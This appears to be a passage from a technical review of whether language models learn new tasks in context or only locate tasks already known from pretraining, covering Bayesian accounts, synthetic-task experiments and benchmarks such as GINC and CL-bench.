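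Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia, with 12 billion weights, copied, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the rules. Training did make a difference. Yang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-weight model on exercises that define a term and then ask a question that depends on the definition. Its accuracy with made-up labels on a question-sorting dataset was 17.6 points higher than after the same amount of training on the original documents, and it also did better with exchanged labels. But the model got no better at the word-ending puzzle, so what it had learned about following labels did not extend to combining rules.

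### Learning a label or learning a task

Some evidence suggests that task location and task learning depend on different parts of a model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, in two ways. The "task recognition" score measured how far a head pushed the output towards the set of possible labels, and the "task learning" score measured how far it favoured the correct label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the top 3% of heads for task recognition cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% for task learning left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30 points. With arbitrary labels, the task learning heads still mattered, but the task recognition heads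 mattered much less. The two kinds of head do have separate effects, but the experiment does not fully justify their names. The "task learning" heads attend mainly to the new input, and with ordinary labels they could be choosing the right one from knowledge acquired in pretraining.

A similar doubt applies to all the tests with arbitrary labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* acknowledges that a model might follow such labels by matching the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from pretraining, which could be considered an advanced form of "task recognition". A model that labels favourable reviews "foo" must have learned from its prompt what "foo" stands for, but it need not have learned to tell praise from complaint, because it could already do that. The same is true of flipped labels, which swap the names of two familiar classes without changing the classes.

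## The Bayesian account, and tests on new tasks

Random labels make models less confident, and flipped labels can make them reverse their answers. A model could show both of these apparent signs of learning while only choosing among tasks it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives each possible explanation a probability before any evidence is considered. Evidence then raises the probability of the explanations that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. In this theory, the explanations are tasks and the evidence is the prompt.

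### How a prompt selects a concept

Xie and colleagues suppose that every document in the training data has a hidden "concept", which determines what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for instance, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. Formally, the concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. Because the concept is hidden, a model in pretraining has to infer it from the earlier sentences to predict the later ones well.

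A few-shot prompt is an odd sort of document. It might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But the examples share a concept, so the model can infer it just as it would for a document. The probability of an output is then a weighted average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

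The sum runs over all the concepts (or is an integral if they form a continuous range). The first factor is the model's prediction given the concept, and the second is the concept's posterior probability. If the biography concept has nearly all the posterior probability, the model outputs "Polish".

By Bayes' rule, a concept's posterior is proportional to its prior times the probability of the prompt under that concept. For a prompt of n examples, the ratio of its probability under a wrong concept to its probability under the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the ratio shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, so the right concept ends up with the higher posterior even if its prior is small.

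The unnatural jumps between examples could prevent this. Xie and colleagues therefore require, for every wrong concept, that

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in each example. Each Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the wrong concept's prediction of one token is from the right concept's. The two ε terms account for how each example starts and for the separator between examples. When this condition holds, the model's preferred answer provably approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. If a wrong concept fails the condition, its predictions must be close to the right concept's, and the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

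The sum includes the input tokens as well as the label. A film review is evidence for a sentiment task even with the wrong label, which fits the small average drop in performance that Min and colleagues found with random labels.

The proof also assumes that the training mixture included the right concept, so it doesn't cover tasks absent from pretraining. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) go further in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proving that a limited number of examples is enough. They conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But they also assume that the pretraining mixture contains the tasks, so their conclusion follows partly from that assumption.

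### A worked example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a model knows three ways of labelling film reviews. Its prior is 0.989 for normal sentiment labels, 0.01 for reversed labels and 0.001 for labels chosen by tossing a coin. Under the normal and reversed rules, a label fits the rule 90% of the time.

| Demonstrations | Posterior: normal | Posterior: reversed | Posterior: coin-flip | Probability of the correct answer |
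|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 8 right and 8 wrong | 0.218 | 0.002 | 0.780 | 0.59 |
| 1 flipped | 0.912 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| 2 flipped | 0.542 | 0.444 | 0.014 | 0.54 |
| 3 flipped | 0.118 | 0.867 | 0.015 | 0.20 |

With eight right and eight wrong labels, the normal and reversed rules each give the sequence a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸, or about 4.3 in a billion. Coin-flipping gives it 0.5¹⁶, which is about 3,500 times larger and more than offsets coin-flipping's tiny prior. The correct answer is still the most likely, so accuracy would not change, but the probability of that answer falls from 0.89 to 0.59.

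After three flipped labels, the reversed answer has a probability of 0.80. The model would then score far below chance against the true labels without having learned a new rule, because the reversed rule was already one of its candidates. A much smaller prior only means that more demonstrations are needed. If the reversed rule started at one in a million, sixteen flipped demonstrations would bring the reversed answer to about 0.87.

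Selection among known tasks can therefore produce both kinds of result. This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory, because its defenders can fit almost any result if they may choose the tasks and their priors after seeing it. A fair test needs a model whose training tasks are known.

### An artificial language with five concepts

Xie and colleagues built such a test, a synthetic dataset called GINC. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained small transformers on these documents, as well as LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step. The prompts contained up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each.

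Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When the training data had only one concept, extra examples didn't help. Models trained on documents with random transitions also failed to learn in context, even though those documents contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

Xie and colleagues then built prompts from five concepts that were absent from the training data, and in-context learning failed. This is a very clear case of task location without task learning.

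GINC also produced a result that the theory doesn't explain. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out documents equally well, but the 16-layer model was more accurate in context, at 85% against 81%. If in-context learning depended only on how well a model fits its training distribution, the two should have been about equally accurate.

### The variety of training tasks

Training on only five concepts does little to make a network learn a method that would work on a sixth. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, varied the number of training tasks in three settings. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The transformer is given a series of draws and predicts the next.

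They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The "memorizing" predictor assumes that the urn is one of those from training, while the "generalizing" predictor allows for any urn that the experimenters' random procedure could have produced. Suppose the training urns had 20% and 60% red balls, and a prompt shows 100 draws from a new urn, 90 of them red. The memorizing predictor settles on the 60% urn and gives red a probability of 0.60, however many more draws follow. If all proportions were equally likely beforehand, the generalizing predictor gives (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.89.

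With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, they generalized first and then switched to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Memorizing fits the training data better but is a more complex solution when there are many tasks to store, and networks tend to find simpler solutions first.

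Both predictors are Bayesian and differ only in their priors, so showing that a model is Bayesian doesn't establish whether it locates tasks or learns them. If the prior covers only stored tasks, inference can only locate one of them, whereas a model with a prior over every possible urn estimates a proportion it never stored, which is task learning in the strict sense.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the two strategies to different circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Below a threshold number of chains, the network identified which memorized chain the sequence came from and used that chain's probabilities. Above the threshold, it found earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and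 based its prediction on the states that had followed them. This procedure also worked on chains outside the training set.

Just above the threshold, though, recall replaced the general procedure after further training. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of a second, higher threshold above which the general procedure lasts, apparently because the network can't store that many chains.

The failure on unseen GINC concepts therefore doesn't show that transformers can't learn a task in context. But the tasks in these studies are "new" only in a narrow sense, because the unseen urns and chains come from the same random procedure as the training ones. The networks learned new members of a family they had been trained on. Real pretraining text is far more varied, but these experiments can't show which side of such a threshold a particular real task falls on.

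### The objection from order

In the worked example, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, because a product is the same whatever the order of its factors. But the models Kossen and colleagues tested favoured whichever labelling rule came last in the prompt. Prompts that alternated normal and flipped labels gave a third set of predictions, and the differences were significant for almost every combination of task and model.

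This rules out the simple learner in the worked example, but not every Bayesian learner. One that expected the rule to change partway through a document would correctly give recent examples more weight. Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't imply that order is irrelevant either, since the examples in a prompt are not independent under their pretraining distribution. In GINC, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, although this may only mean that small networks approximate the ideal learner poorly.

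In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) devised a more general test for data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses and generates some more itself. The generated tosses add no information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's forecast. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner must have it if it treats the order as irrelevant.

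Most of the models stayed close to a reference Bayesian learner when they generated 25 tosses, but drifted from it more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the rule in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in plain language. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

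Their long runs are a harsh test, as they point out, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. On the coin tosses, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because the newer models were instruction-tuned. The results are evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but Bayesian inference could still be a fair approximation for a pretrained model that predicts one label at a time.

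### Two people's private messages

A theory of selection can explain results with familiar tasks, so the natural next step is to try a task that pretraining could not have contained. Kossen and colleagues made one from private Slack messages that two of them had sent each other. The model had to name the writer of a message such as "The vacation is 16 days!" After the researchers removed items such as links and meeting notes, 58 messages by one writer and 51 by the other remained.

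The LLaMa-2 models became more accurate with more demonstrations, and larger models did better. Every model Kossen and colleagues tried beat guessing except Falcon-7B-Instruct. They concluded that models can learn "truly novel tasks" in context.

The link between these messages and these writers was certainly new, which makes the test stronger than one that only renames familiar classes such as praise and complaint. But Kossen and colleagues accept that a model may have a general notion of identifying authors. It has also learned about formality, punctuation and tone in pretraining, and could succeed by finding which of these features separates the two people. That would still be task learning in the strict sense, because only the prompt supplies the link, though the model would be building it from familiar features. The evidence is also slight, since it comes from 109 messages between one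 pair of colleagues.

### Parity, mazes and vending machines

De Wynter approached the question from learning theory, in a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses a version of "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner sees examples drawn from one distribution, and its error on inputs drawn from another must then satisfy

Pr(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ are both below one half. In words, the learner must probably be approximately right. Nothing in the definition requires the learner to change its weights, so a model with demonstrations in its prompt qualifies as a candidate. Whether it meets the bound is a matter for experiment. The usual textbook definition draws the test inputs from the same distribution as the examples, so de Wynter sets a higher standard.

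The experiments covered nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros, whether a string contains "abcabb", and whether a series of moves solves a maze. Four models, including GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 demonstrations in the prompt. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task would score at most 95%.

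Accuracy generally rose with more demonstrations and peaked at 50 to 100, many more than few-shot prompts usually include. Averaged over the models, the best prompt reached 94% for finding "abcabb" but only 63% for solving mazes, although a simple machine with no separate memory can do either task. Accuracy also fell as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the demonstrations, most of all with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

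The strings were new, but many of the tasks, such as parity and mazes, are standard problems in computer science. Most of the prompts also described the task in words, so the prompts without a description are a better test of learning from demonstrations. On one maze task, average accuracy with these prompts rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with a hundred. But de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which is why 9% is far below chance for a yes-or-no question. Part of the gain must therefore have come from learning the answer format.

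Standard methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on half of the tasks where de Wynter compared them, but the standard methods had 2,000 training examples, while the models had at most 100 demonstrations. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expected to do better but still be unreliable when the inputs change.

### Invented laws and altered facts

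Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on richer material with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 long contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for a new product. Experts invented material, altered real facts or chose obscure and recent sources so that models could not rely on what they already knew. As a check, the researchers tested one model without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

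With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The gap between these scores and the result without context is good evidence that the models acquired something from the prompt. Dou and colleagues still describe the ability as remarkably poor, and found that models often failed because they ignored information in the context.

The strict scoring makes the results look worse than they otherwise might. A task has about 17 criteria on average, and according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a response must meet all of them to count. A model that met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 24% of the tasks.

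Later scores are hard to compare. *Shapley Context Pruning* (July 2026), a paper on shortening prompts, reran the benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.4 itself passed 3.7% of the tasks, and a Gemini Pro model passed 6.6%. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's low score mainly to format errors and suggests the judge was also strict, so the figures don't show that newer models learn less from context.

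Most of CL-bench also tests a different skill from learning by demonstration, because the context usually states the new rules outright. The tasks closest to learning by demonstration are a group of 199 in which the model must find a pattern in experimental data or work within a simulated environment. The models solved 11.8% of these on average, their lowest score in any category.
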